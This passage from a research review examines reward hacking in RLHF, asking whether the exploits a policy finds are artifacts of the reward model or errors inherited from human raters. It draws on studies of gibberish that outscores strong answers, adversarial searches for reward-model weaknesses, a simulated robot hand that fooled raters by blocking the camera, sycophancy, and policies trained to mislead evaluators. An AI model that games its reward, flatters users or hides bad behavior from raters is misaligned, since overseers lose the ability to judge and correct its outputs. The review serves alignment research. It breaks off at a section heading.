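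Removing the reward model would not remove the weaknesses it inherits from raters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought it should eliminate the worry about fragile reward models, whereas Gleave suspected that the same problem would survive in a less visible form, because the method starts from the same mathematical objective. Either way, the comparisons still come from people, and a policy can still learn from them to favor confidence over accuracy.

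### A mix that depends on conditions

Gleave took an intermediate position. He divided the possible failures of RLHF into three:

- Raters reward the wrong thing, for instance because an output fools them.
- The reward model fails to predict the raters' judgment and rewards the wrong thing.
- Training produces a policy that is capable enough to be dangerous and pursues something other than the reward.

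He found all three plausible and saw no specific reason to rank fooled raters, or a policy with other aims, substantially above a mispredicting reward model. Greenblatt disagreed because he didn't see how misprediction alone would lead to anything dangerous. They were ranking risks, not estimating how common each kind of exploit is. Someone could think artifacts are far more common than transferred exploits and still worry more about transferred exploits.

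The training score's error has a shared part, where raters are fooled too, and a private part, where the reward model mispredicts the raters. Neither part covers a policy with other aims. It could earn high scores with good answers throughout training and behave differently later, so measuring how often raters accept wrong answers would not reveal it.

Greenblatt and Gleave also used the term "reward hacking" differently. Greenblatt used it for failures in which people are fooled, and called a mispredicting reward model a problem of sample efficiency. Gleave used it for exploiting the reward model. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of "reward hacking" about whether people were fooled unless the writer defines the term.

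The exchange suggests that the proportions depend on several conditions. More frequent labeling gives raters more chances to remove artifacts. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy's outputs closer to those raters have already judged. Task difficulty also matters, because Gleave's concession about corrective labels no longer holds once outputs become too complex for people to judge.

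As a partial solution for that case, Gleave considered training a reward model to predict "I don't know" where a person couldn't judge. Developers could then use a stronger method of evaluation, such as a debate between AI systems. But the model would first have to detect the outputs designed to exploit it, a problem he thought was far from solved, though probably easier than making the model fully robust.

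Artifacts could also lead to transferred exploits. Gleave worried that once training has mistakenly rewarded a bad behavior, later corrections might train the policy to hide it better instead of removing it. An exploit that at first fooled only the reward model could then develop into one that fools people. Greenblatt thought such side effects were mostly innocuous. Neither offered a measurement, and the answer matters a great deal to the case for artifacts, which assumes that each correction removes the exploit without side effects.

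Fresh labels can raise the share of exploits that transfer to people, even if no policy learns to hide anything. In a hypothetical example, a policy has 80 artifacts and 20 transferred exploits. Each round of labeling removes half of the artifacts and none of the transferred exploits, and no new ones appear. After two rounds, 20 of each remain, so the transferred share has risen from 20% to 50%.

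| | Artifacts | Transferred exploits | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one round | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| After two rounds | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After three rounds | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The policy has improved, since the number of exploits fell from 100 to 30, but most of the remaining ones now fool people. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky could both be right, he that fresh labels repair the reward model and Yudkowsky about the remaining errors.

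Gleave proposed a procedure to measure how much extra labeling and computing time it takes to repair a fragile reward model. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on the policy's outputs, and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again, repeating the cycle until the reward model agreed with the raters. The final policy would not have been rewarded for exploits that raters caught along the way. Developers would then compare the total labels and computing time with what ordinary RLHF requires.

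This procedure would reveal much less about transferred exploits, since they fool the raters in every round. A developer who saw the reward model and the raters begin to agree might conclude that the problem was solved, when only the errors private to the reward model had been removed.

The mixed answer is testable only if researchers can identify in advance which conditions favor which kind of error, because otherwise it fits any result. The proportion of each kind also depends on the raters, since an output that fools a hurried user may not fool a specialist.

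### Where the answers disagree

The three answers lead to different expectations on four questions:

| Question | Mostly artifacts | Mostly inherited | A mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people recognize the exploits? | Usually, from the output itself | Often not, even when they try | It depends on the task and the rater |
| Where do reward-model biases come from? | Gaps in the labels | The raters' own preferences | Both, and pretraining |
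| What happens to raters in experiments and in the field? | They become no easier to mislead | They approve more wrong outputs | The effect varies with time, skill and tools |
| How does the mix change? | New artifacts appear and fresh labels remove them | Shared error dominates as reward models improve | Optimization and better reward models may pull in different directions |

Whether raters recognize the exploits matters most to the case for artifacts, because the repair process stops working if raters miss them or notice them and approve anyway.

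Researchers have to compare the reward model with its raters on the same outputs to find where a bias came from. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, while the reward model's scores imply 75%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the raters' preference is about 0.41 points and the reward model's is about 1.10. The raters' preference would then account for a little over a third of the reward model's bias toward length, and the rest would be error that the raters don't share.

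Experiments and ordinary use give different evidence about whether raters are fooled. In an experiment, researchers can choose questions with known answers and count the raters' mistakes, but they also choose the raters, the time limit and the tools. Ordinary users ask their own questions and take as long as they like. Their votes show which answers they approve of, but there is usually no independent record of whether those answers were right.

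The mix of exploits may also change during a training run, so one measurement is not enough. If the policy is mainly finding artifacts of the reward model, human approval should level off or fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. If it is mainly exploiting weaknesses the model inherited from human raters, approval should rise with the score while accuracy stays flat.

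## Outputs that reward models score highly and people reject

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found that human approval fell while a reward model's scores kept rising. They used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two. To find out when the scores would stop being useful, they trained a range of policies against one early reward model, with drift penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

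Light optimization against the reward model produced summaries that the labelers liked more. As optimization continued, their approval fell further behind the reward model's predictions. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

The most heavily optimized summaries are bad. One post came from a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with an obscene request to change "this" policy. Nearly the same misspelled phrases appear in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an employee who watches Netflix all day, and most of the samples end with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so the reward model was probably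 still responding to content while also rewarding a style that readers did not want.

Some of that style may come from a misleading pattern in the data. In a separate test, the researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about 66% of the time. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, so a closing question often belongs in a good summary, and the model seems to have learned to reward the question even where it doesn't belong. The pleas for help look like an extreme form of the same preference, although they came from training against an earlier model.

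A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the pointless question only about 26% of the time. But it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. On a more ordinary test, in which labelers made small edits to improve a summary, it preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%).

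The fall in approval is strong evidence of artifacts, but it measures only the net effect. A policy could gain some approval through habits that mislead people and lose more through habits that annoy them, and the labelers' overall preference would show only the loss. Summaries are also unusually easy to check, since a labeler only has to read the original post. These labelers had detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room where the researchers answered questions. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). A hurried annotator checking a long program would be much easier to fool than these labelers were.

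### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2020, but a determined search can still find nonsense that they rate above good answers. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies against two recent Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which ranked first and sixth on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The study then generated eight outputs for each of 100 test prompts and compared their scores with those of answers written by GPT-5.

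| Output | Average score, first-place model | Average score, sixth-place model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Gibberish found by the search | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |

The gibberish outputs are repetitive strings of broken words, code and fragments of several languages. On both reward models, 98% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. If the scores are Bradley-Terry strengths, the 16-point lead on the first-place model implies that raters would choose the gibberish in all but about one in ten million comparisons.

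The random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers and almost never beat them, so both reward models give most nonsense low scores. The high scores therefore depend on particular patterns that the search had to find, rather than on erratic scoring of text unlike the training data, which would rate some nonsense highly by luck.

Ordinary training would have difficulty reaching those patterns. The researchers skipped the usual step of turning the policy's output into text before the reward model scores it, so the search did not have to produce readable language. Even then, the policy trained against the first-place model started with a score of about −17 and improved only slowly for the first 500 steps. When the researchers cut the final gibberish to less than half its length, both reward models gave it low or negative scores. A policy in normal RLHF starts with readable answers that already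 score well, and most small steps toward gibberish would lower its score, so reinforcement learning would usually discourage them.

Zhang and colleagues report no test with human raters, but they describe the outputs as nonsensical, and it is safe to presume that people would reject pages of broken fragments. The reward models are also imperfect surrogates for people, because their developers used both human and AI judgments to prepare the training data. The experiment does show that a reward model can rank high on a benchmark and still make enormous errors that no reader would share.

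### Readable answers that people judged worse

The Adv-RM search, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, produces outputs that are closer to normal answers, and its developers at Nvidia and Georgia Tech did ask people about them. It uses two reward models, the target and a second one for comparison. If the target scores an output above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the policy receives

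$$R_{\text{target}}(x,y) - \lambda\, R_{\text{second}}(x,y)$$

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which weighted a low score from the second model much more heavily than a high score from the target. The policy learned to write answers that the target scored highly and the second model scored very low.

Each targeted reward model had its own weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B overrated answers without punctuation.

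To confirm that these answers were poor, the researchers had four annotators compare them with ordinary answers to the same prompts. The annotators did not know which method had produced which answer, and they could call the two similar. The researchers counted a success when the target preferred the answer found by search and the annotators preferred the ordinary one. They repeated the test with two AI judges, and also tested a policy trained against the target for three times the duration that gave the best results. The table gives the success rates.

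| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Extended training, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 samples per method, and all but the 100% have standard errors of five or six percentage points. They are still the most direct evidence here that people reject readable outputs that strong reward models overrate. Some of the remaining 17% and 21% of Adv-RM's outputs may have been about as good as the ordinary answer, rather than exploits that also fooled people.

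Llama 405B detected far fewer of the failures in Llama-Nemotron 70B than people did. The two models belong to the same family, so they may miss the same faults. The researchers warn that these outputs can also fool AI judges, which would make an attack look less successful than it was. In any study that uses AI judges in place of people, an artifact could also pass for a good answer.

Adv-RM's high success rate doesn't show what fraction of all exploits are artifacts, because the search selects for errors that reward models don't share. If both models had learned from their raters to overvalue a confident tone, a confident wrong answer would score well on both, and the formula would penalize it. Bad answers that every reward model overrates are the most likely to fool people too, and the paper acknowledges that the method can miss them.

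The same design also complicates the paper's finding that outputs that fooled one reward model rarely fooled the others. Transfer was weak from the Skywork model and absent between the two Nemotron models, which suggests that the errors are specific to each model. However, Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second model in the searches against the other two, so those searches penalized any output that it also scored highly. The search against Llama-Nemotron used a different second model, an unnamed one belonging to the researchers, so the failure of its outputs to fool Nemotron 340B is better evidence of model-specific errors.

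Reward models also make mistakes that people avoid, even on text that wasn't written to fool them. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) introduced a test called contrast instructions, built from existing datasets for tasks such as summarization and translation. It pairs similar instructions that call for different responses and checks whether a reward model matches each response to the right instruction. The reward models did significantly worse than people. A model with this weakness could overrate a fluent answer to a slightly different question, which an attentive rater would mark down. But the test measures how well reward models rank existing responses, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the weakness.

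### Repairing the reward model

If artifacts are as easy to repair as Greenblatt argued, retraining on them should make them harder to find. Adv-RM's developers tested this by adding about 1,000 such outputs to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer automatically marked as better. They then trained a new reward model, searched it for weaknesses and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

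Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies in conventional RLHF. The best policy was only slightly better in a test where a reward model supplied the true scores, so the main gain was stability. AI models judged the policies in all these experiments, so it is unclear whether people would have seen the same improvement. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, three times as much as conventional RLHF.

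This is encouraging, given Gleave's worry that the number of corrections might grow exponentially. At most a few thousand examples stopped this search, so the reward model must have generalized from them to similar faults. But the researchers tested it against the same kind of search that had produced the examples, and another search might find different faults. Adding many more examples made the trained policies worse, possibly because the examples were too alike.

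*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates the search in another way. Its method, REFORM, generates an answer word by word, using the reward model's own scores to steer toward answers that the model scores wrongly. These include good answers scored too low and bad answers scored too high, though only the latter are exploits. REFORM found more of the underrated good answers than simpler methods did. For overrated bad answers, random wording changes and prompting a language model to alter particular features also worked reasonably well, so some exploits can be found with simple methods.

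Researchers retrained reward models on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, adding roughly 10% more comparisons. To test the new models, they padded answers with unnecessary text, or repeated, capitalized or misspelled the answers' harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in the originals, though capitalization was an exception. Retraining slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered answers, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

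A person would rarely mistake a dangerous answer for a harmless one because of a misspelled word, so most of these failures are probably artifacts of the reward models. But Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, not human raters, judged whether REFORM's answers were good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang say generating every possible failure may be intractable, and they don't claim that the repaired models are robust in general.

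Greenblatt's repair process depends on raters noticing each exploit. Both methods avoid this weakness by labeling one answer as worse in advance. This works when the search reliably produces bad answers, but it can't identify a persuasive mistake that the search never produced.

### How often ordinary training finds artifacts

An adversarial search can show that many artifacts exist, but not that normal training finds many of them. The last column of the Adv-RM table is more relevant to normal training. Even after three times the useful amount of training, the policies produced outputs that the reward model preferred and people thought worse in only 18% to 24% of cases. The researchers say that in their experiments such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

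Even this rate may overstate the effect of training, because reward models and people disagree about many ordinary outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with individual labelers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from a policy not yet trained with reinforcement learning, while labelers agreed with each other on 70.8%. Without a similar baseline for Adv-RM's policies, nobody can tell how much of the 18% to 24% came from optimization.

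Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement after reinforcement learning with their normal settings. The reward model and the labelers agreed on 62.3% of comparisons, while labelers agreed with each other on 60.4%, give or take six points. If the reward model had been favoring summaries with obvious faults, people should have agreed with each other much more often than with the model. However, both summaries in each comparison came from the same policy, so the test would miss a fault that appeared in every summary, since it would not affect which one people or the reward model preferred.

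Labelers preferred the larger trained policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. RLHF could therefore produce summaries that people liked at one setting and nonsense at another.

The nonsense came from a policy that had moved very far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 250. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula:

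$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries gives a divergence of only about 6.6. Comparing the two divergences exaggerates the difference in optimization pressure on the reward model, because reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score. Still, a developer would have to make the drift penalty much weaker to get summaries like the one about gymnastics.

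Results from Adv-RM also suggest that a search finds a different kind of error than ordinary outputs contain. Following Gao and colleagues' work on scaling laws for over-optimization, the researchers used a stronger reward model in place of human raters. Disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality among answers from the starting policy (a correlation of −0.05), but it was strongly associated with lower quality among answers from the search (−0.70). Developers could use disagreement to flag the extreme cases, but it would be little help in finding the smaller errors in ordinary answers.

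What users see also depends on which policies developers release. A developer who finds gibberish in a few samples can stop training earlier, strengthen the drift penalty, or collect new labels. Obvious artifacts are therefore probably rarer in released systems than in training runs, but checking samples would not filter out a habit that the developer's own raters like.

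## Which reward-model biases come from the raters

In two early OpenAI experiments, researchers closely examined their policies' behavior and found habits that raters had rewarded but developers did not want.

The first experiment, run with DeepMind, trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people choosing between clips could not judge depth well enough to tell. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth. More labels from the original view would probably have kept rewarding this behavior.

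In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors judged clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, which accounts for careless mistakes but not for a camera angle that misleads every rater in the same way.

The same paper describes a failure that involved no human raters. When the researchers collected all their labels at the start of training, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. A program generated the labels in this test from the game's true score, but the reward model had learned only part of that score. The remedy was to keep collecting labels during training, whereas the robot hand problem required a better view.

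The second experiment is harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train policies that summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The policies became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant opening material. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

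The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suggest, but did not confirm, that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. During training, the researchers kept collecting labels and retrained the reward model 19 times, but the copying continued. Labelers' standards also differed somewhat from the researchers'. When choosing among four options for Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

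A copied sentence is usually true, so these labelers may not have been fooled; they may only have rewarded a habit that the developers did not want. The robot hand is the clearer case of raters being fooled, because the robot was not holding the object.

### How to trace a bias

Most biases are less visible than a hand in front of a camera. To find out whether raters share a reward model's preference for, say, long answers, researchers can take four steps:

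1. Look through the comparisons that trained the reward model. Among pairs where only one output has the feature, count how often raters chose it.
2. Write new pairs of outputs that differ in that feature and as little else as possible.
3. Ask people to choose between the outputs in each new pair, and score the same pairs with the reward model.
4. Compare how often people and the reward model favor the feature.

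A bias present in both can transfer to people, and one present only in the reward model cannot.

Only the new pairs can show whether the feature itself affects people, so the first step isn't enough. Long answers often contain more information, so a reward model could learn to reward length from raters who care only about information, just as it might overvalue the word "because".

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) took all four steps for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to have more of a feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it. Because any rewrite also changes things like tidiness, the researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original.

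The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. For every feature except vagueness, they recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a service that supplies participants for online studies. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted. Participants had to justify their choices in writing, which probably made them more careful than a typical paid annotator, so their answers may understate the biases of hurried raters.

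### Length, jargon and vagueness

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. About 90 pairs per feature produced a clear majority, so the human figures have a standard error of roughly four or five points, and gaps of 26 points are much too large to be chance.

On balance, therefore, people disliked padding, and a policy that padded its answers to please these reward models would lose approval. People can dislike added words and still choose longer answers in ordinary comparisons, where extra length usually brings extra content. Wen and colleagues' view that raters tend to approve long answers concerns ordinary answers, as does the correlation between length and raters' choices in earlier research cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so neither need conflict with this result.

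Jargon shows how a reward model might learn from labels a preference that people don't have. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, the labels favored that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, which differed mainly in jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. The reward models' rate was 47.5%, much closer to the training labels than to people's choices. A plausible explanation is that technical terms in the training data often appeared in more expert answers, and the models learned to reward the terms along with the expertise.

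The same explanation works less well for length. People leaned against longer answers in the controlled pairs, and length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample. So there is no obvious reason in this sample for a reward model to favor long answers. The preference may come from the rest of the data or from the language models used to initialize the reward models.

The length test also did not fully isolate length. In one sample pair, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", which is both longer and more technical. If many of the rewrites were like this, some of people's apparent dislike of length was actually dislike of jargon.

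The reward models also preferred vague answers far more often than people did, choosing answers that touched on many points without detail in about 61% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove false, so raters may penalize them less in ordinary comparisons. The evidence about people is weaker here, because the questions were about technical research and the annotators were three of the paper's own authors, who knew the subject but also knew the purpose of the study.

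### Lists

The clearest preference that people and reward models shared was for structured formatting. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. In the training data, when only one answer used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that preference models commonly favor lists, emojis and other style markers, and that training can easily amplify this.

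The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of the formatting pairs, but much of their agreement comes from both choosing lists so often. Two judges who each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19% of pairs.

A preference that raters and the reward model share may not be an error. If two answers have the same content, the one with a list may be easier to read, and raters are then right to prefer it. Formatting becomes an exploit when it gets a worse answer accepted, which these pairs did not test.

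### Agreement and flattery

The best evidence that raters and reward models share an error concerns their preference for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one, which is a mistake and not only a matter of taste. Optimizing outputs against preference models sometimes made the outputs less truthful and more agreeable.

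Bharadwaj and colleagues found much less effect from flattering language. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often. The two results are compatible. The 2025 participants judged replies to opinions that the researchers had generated, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and praise for a stranger's opinion probably has less effect than support for one's own. Some of the added flattery was also obvious, and readers can spot a compliment more easily than an answer that misstates facts to agree with them.

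The reward models and people favored flattery at similar average rates, but the same outputs didn't always fool both. The models and the human majority made different choices in 40.6% of pairs. When people choose each version half the time, random guessing would produce 50% disagreement, so the models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would like.

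AI judges had a much stronger preference, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A policy trained on their verdicts could become more flattering than human raters would want, and the raters would not be the cause.

Newer work also points to training after the initial learning from text, although not specifically to raters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models and present in every model that had gone through later training. That training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, as well as training on preferences, so the examples could be partly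 responsible.

It is also unclear whether raters notice when an answer panders to them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. A rater who enjoys flattery and one who doesn't recognize it would give an answer the same label, but a warning about flattery might help only the second.

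Assertiveness was not among the five features, although Wen and colleagues list it with flattery and length as winning raters' approval. Testing it would require pairs of responses that make the same claims with different levels of confidence. Some of the claims would have to be wrong, since confidence in a correct answer may be useful to the reader.

### Removing a bias as a test of its source

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the five biases. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and retrained the reward models on the edited comparisons. This trained the models not to score an answer higher for having the feature.

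Another way to check whether people share a reward model's bias is to remove the bias and measure how the model's agreement with them changes. Agreement should rise if only the model has the bias and fall if people share it. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the models favored it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
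|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The results for jargon and vagueness fit a bias that people mostly don't share. Disagreement between the models and people about lists and flattery rose slightly, which would be expected if the models had not been overrating them, but those changes could be chance. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for jargon fell to just over 23% of pairs, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Scores on the original RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

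Developers can please their raters while training out a bias that only the reward model has, but to train out one that the raters share, they have to decide that the raters are wrong. That decision is debatable when raters prefer lists but easy to defend when they prefer agreeable falsehoods.

### Preferences from before the labels

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences from pretraining survive training on human comparisons. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

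Earlier work with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues extended the test to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the questions. When the answer had to be something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before reward-model training.

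The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

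Identical labels can't explain a difference between two models, so at least one model in each pair must misrepresent the raters. The experiment doesn't show which one, because no people answered the questions. It also tested single words, and a policy that writes whole paragraphs may gain little reward from exploiting a preference between "Love" and "Freedom".

A bias that a reward model picks up in pretraining may still match what raters like, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. The reverse happened with jargon, which the training labels mildly favored but people disliked once it was isolated. Knowing where a bias came from helps developers fix it, but they have to test it on people to predict whether it will transfer.

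### When the reward model rejects the label

Some disagreements between a reward model and its raters may be due to faulty labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that was trained on 160,800 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness published by Anthropic. After training, the model still gave the higher score to the text the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, which the researchers call "alignment resistance". The model disagreed with the label both before and after training in 18% of all pairs, and it went from agreeing to disagreeing in another 8%.

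That figure does not measure bias. If raters split 74 to 26 on every pair, a reward model that always picked the majority choice would still contradict 26% of the individual labels. Real raters disagree about this much, as the labelers did in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark which texts were helpful and harmless. In 73% of pairs, its marks did not separate the two texts. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right throughout, but on only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong throughout. The researchers conclude that unclear or noisy labels are partly responsible for the resistance.

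GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model might instead share a notion of helpfulness from pretraining that differs from the raters', which would produce the same results. Revel and colleagues consider this possibility but could not test it because they had no access to the pretraining data. Asking new people to judge the resisted pairs would help tell the two explanations apart. If they agreed with the models, the original labels were probably mistakes. If they made the same choices as the original raters, the models had a bias of their own.

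Training on these comparisons reduced the reward model's bias toward eloquent text. With the other labeled features held equal, the advantage for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while harmless text went from a 0.85-point disadvantage to a 2.09-point advantage. Some of the bias toward eloquence therefore predated these raters' labels. It may have come from pretraining or from the model's earlier training data, which included other human comparisons.

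The researchers also found that the reward model was biased toward positive language. They had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the original labels dropped by three points to 71%. When the rejected text became more positive, the odds that the model would newly disagree with the label rose by about 12%. But no human raters judged the reworded texts, which might have swayed people too.

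The table shows how large each of these biases is in people and in reward models. Each percentage is the share of controlled pairs in which people or the models favored the version with more of the feature.

| Bias | In people | In reward models | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user over a correct answer | Some of the time | Some of the time | Partly the raters |
| Lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% | Mostly the raters |
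| Copied sentences in summaries | Preferred to human-written summaries | Enough to produce copying policies | The raters or their instructions |
| Assertive tone | Tends to win approval | Not compared | Probably the raters |
| Flattering language | About 50% | Somewhat less than people | No clear bias toward it |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Labels in which jargon accompanied other qualities |
| Added length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Unclear |
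| Vagueness | Much less than the models | About 61% | Unclear, possibly labels that seldom penalize vague claims |
| Positive tone | Not compared | About 12% higher odds of contradicting a label | Unclear |
| Words about achievement or relationships | Not compared | 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations between model families | Pretraining |

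## The direct test: does training against a reward model make raters err more?

A bias that people share with a reward model matters only if a policy learns to exploit it and people then accept more wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 150 hours of human evaluation. They trained policies by RLHF on tasks with known answers and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. People accepted many more wrong outputs after training. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reported serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues trained their policies. This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce the effect more than it weakens the human results themselves.

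### Two tasks and three training scores

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it.

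For programming they used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, 34 on average, which run a program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both policies started as small open models, Llama-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to raise one of three training scores:

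- **General reward model (questions):** It learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.
- **Task-specific reward model (questions):** It learned from people's verdicts on arguments written by humans or GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts, without a time limit, for a study of AI debate.
- **Fixed rule (programs):** The researchers wrote this by hand, because they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model.

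To design the rule, the researchers ran a pilot study of how people check programs. Participants often wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The rule therefore gave a program one point if it passed the two easiest benchmark tests and zero otherwise. A test counted as easy if many of the starting policy's programs passed it.

The researchers built this rule to copy the raters' habits, although unit tests don't normally stand in for a human reviewer. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters and higher than the 0.49 correlation between true correctness and the raters' verdicts. The programming experiment can therefore show whether outputs that exploit a good copy of the raters also fool people, but not whether a reward model would learn the same weaknesses from labels.

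### The people who judged the outputs
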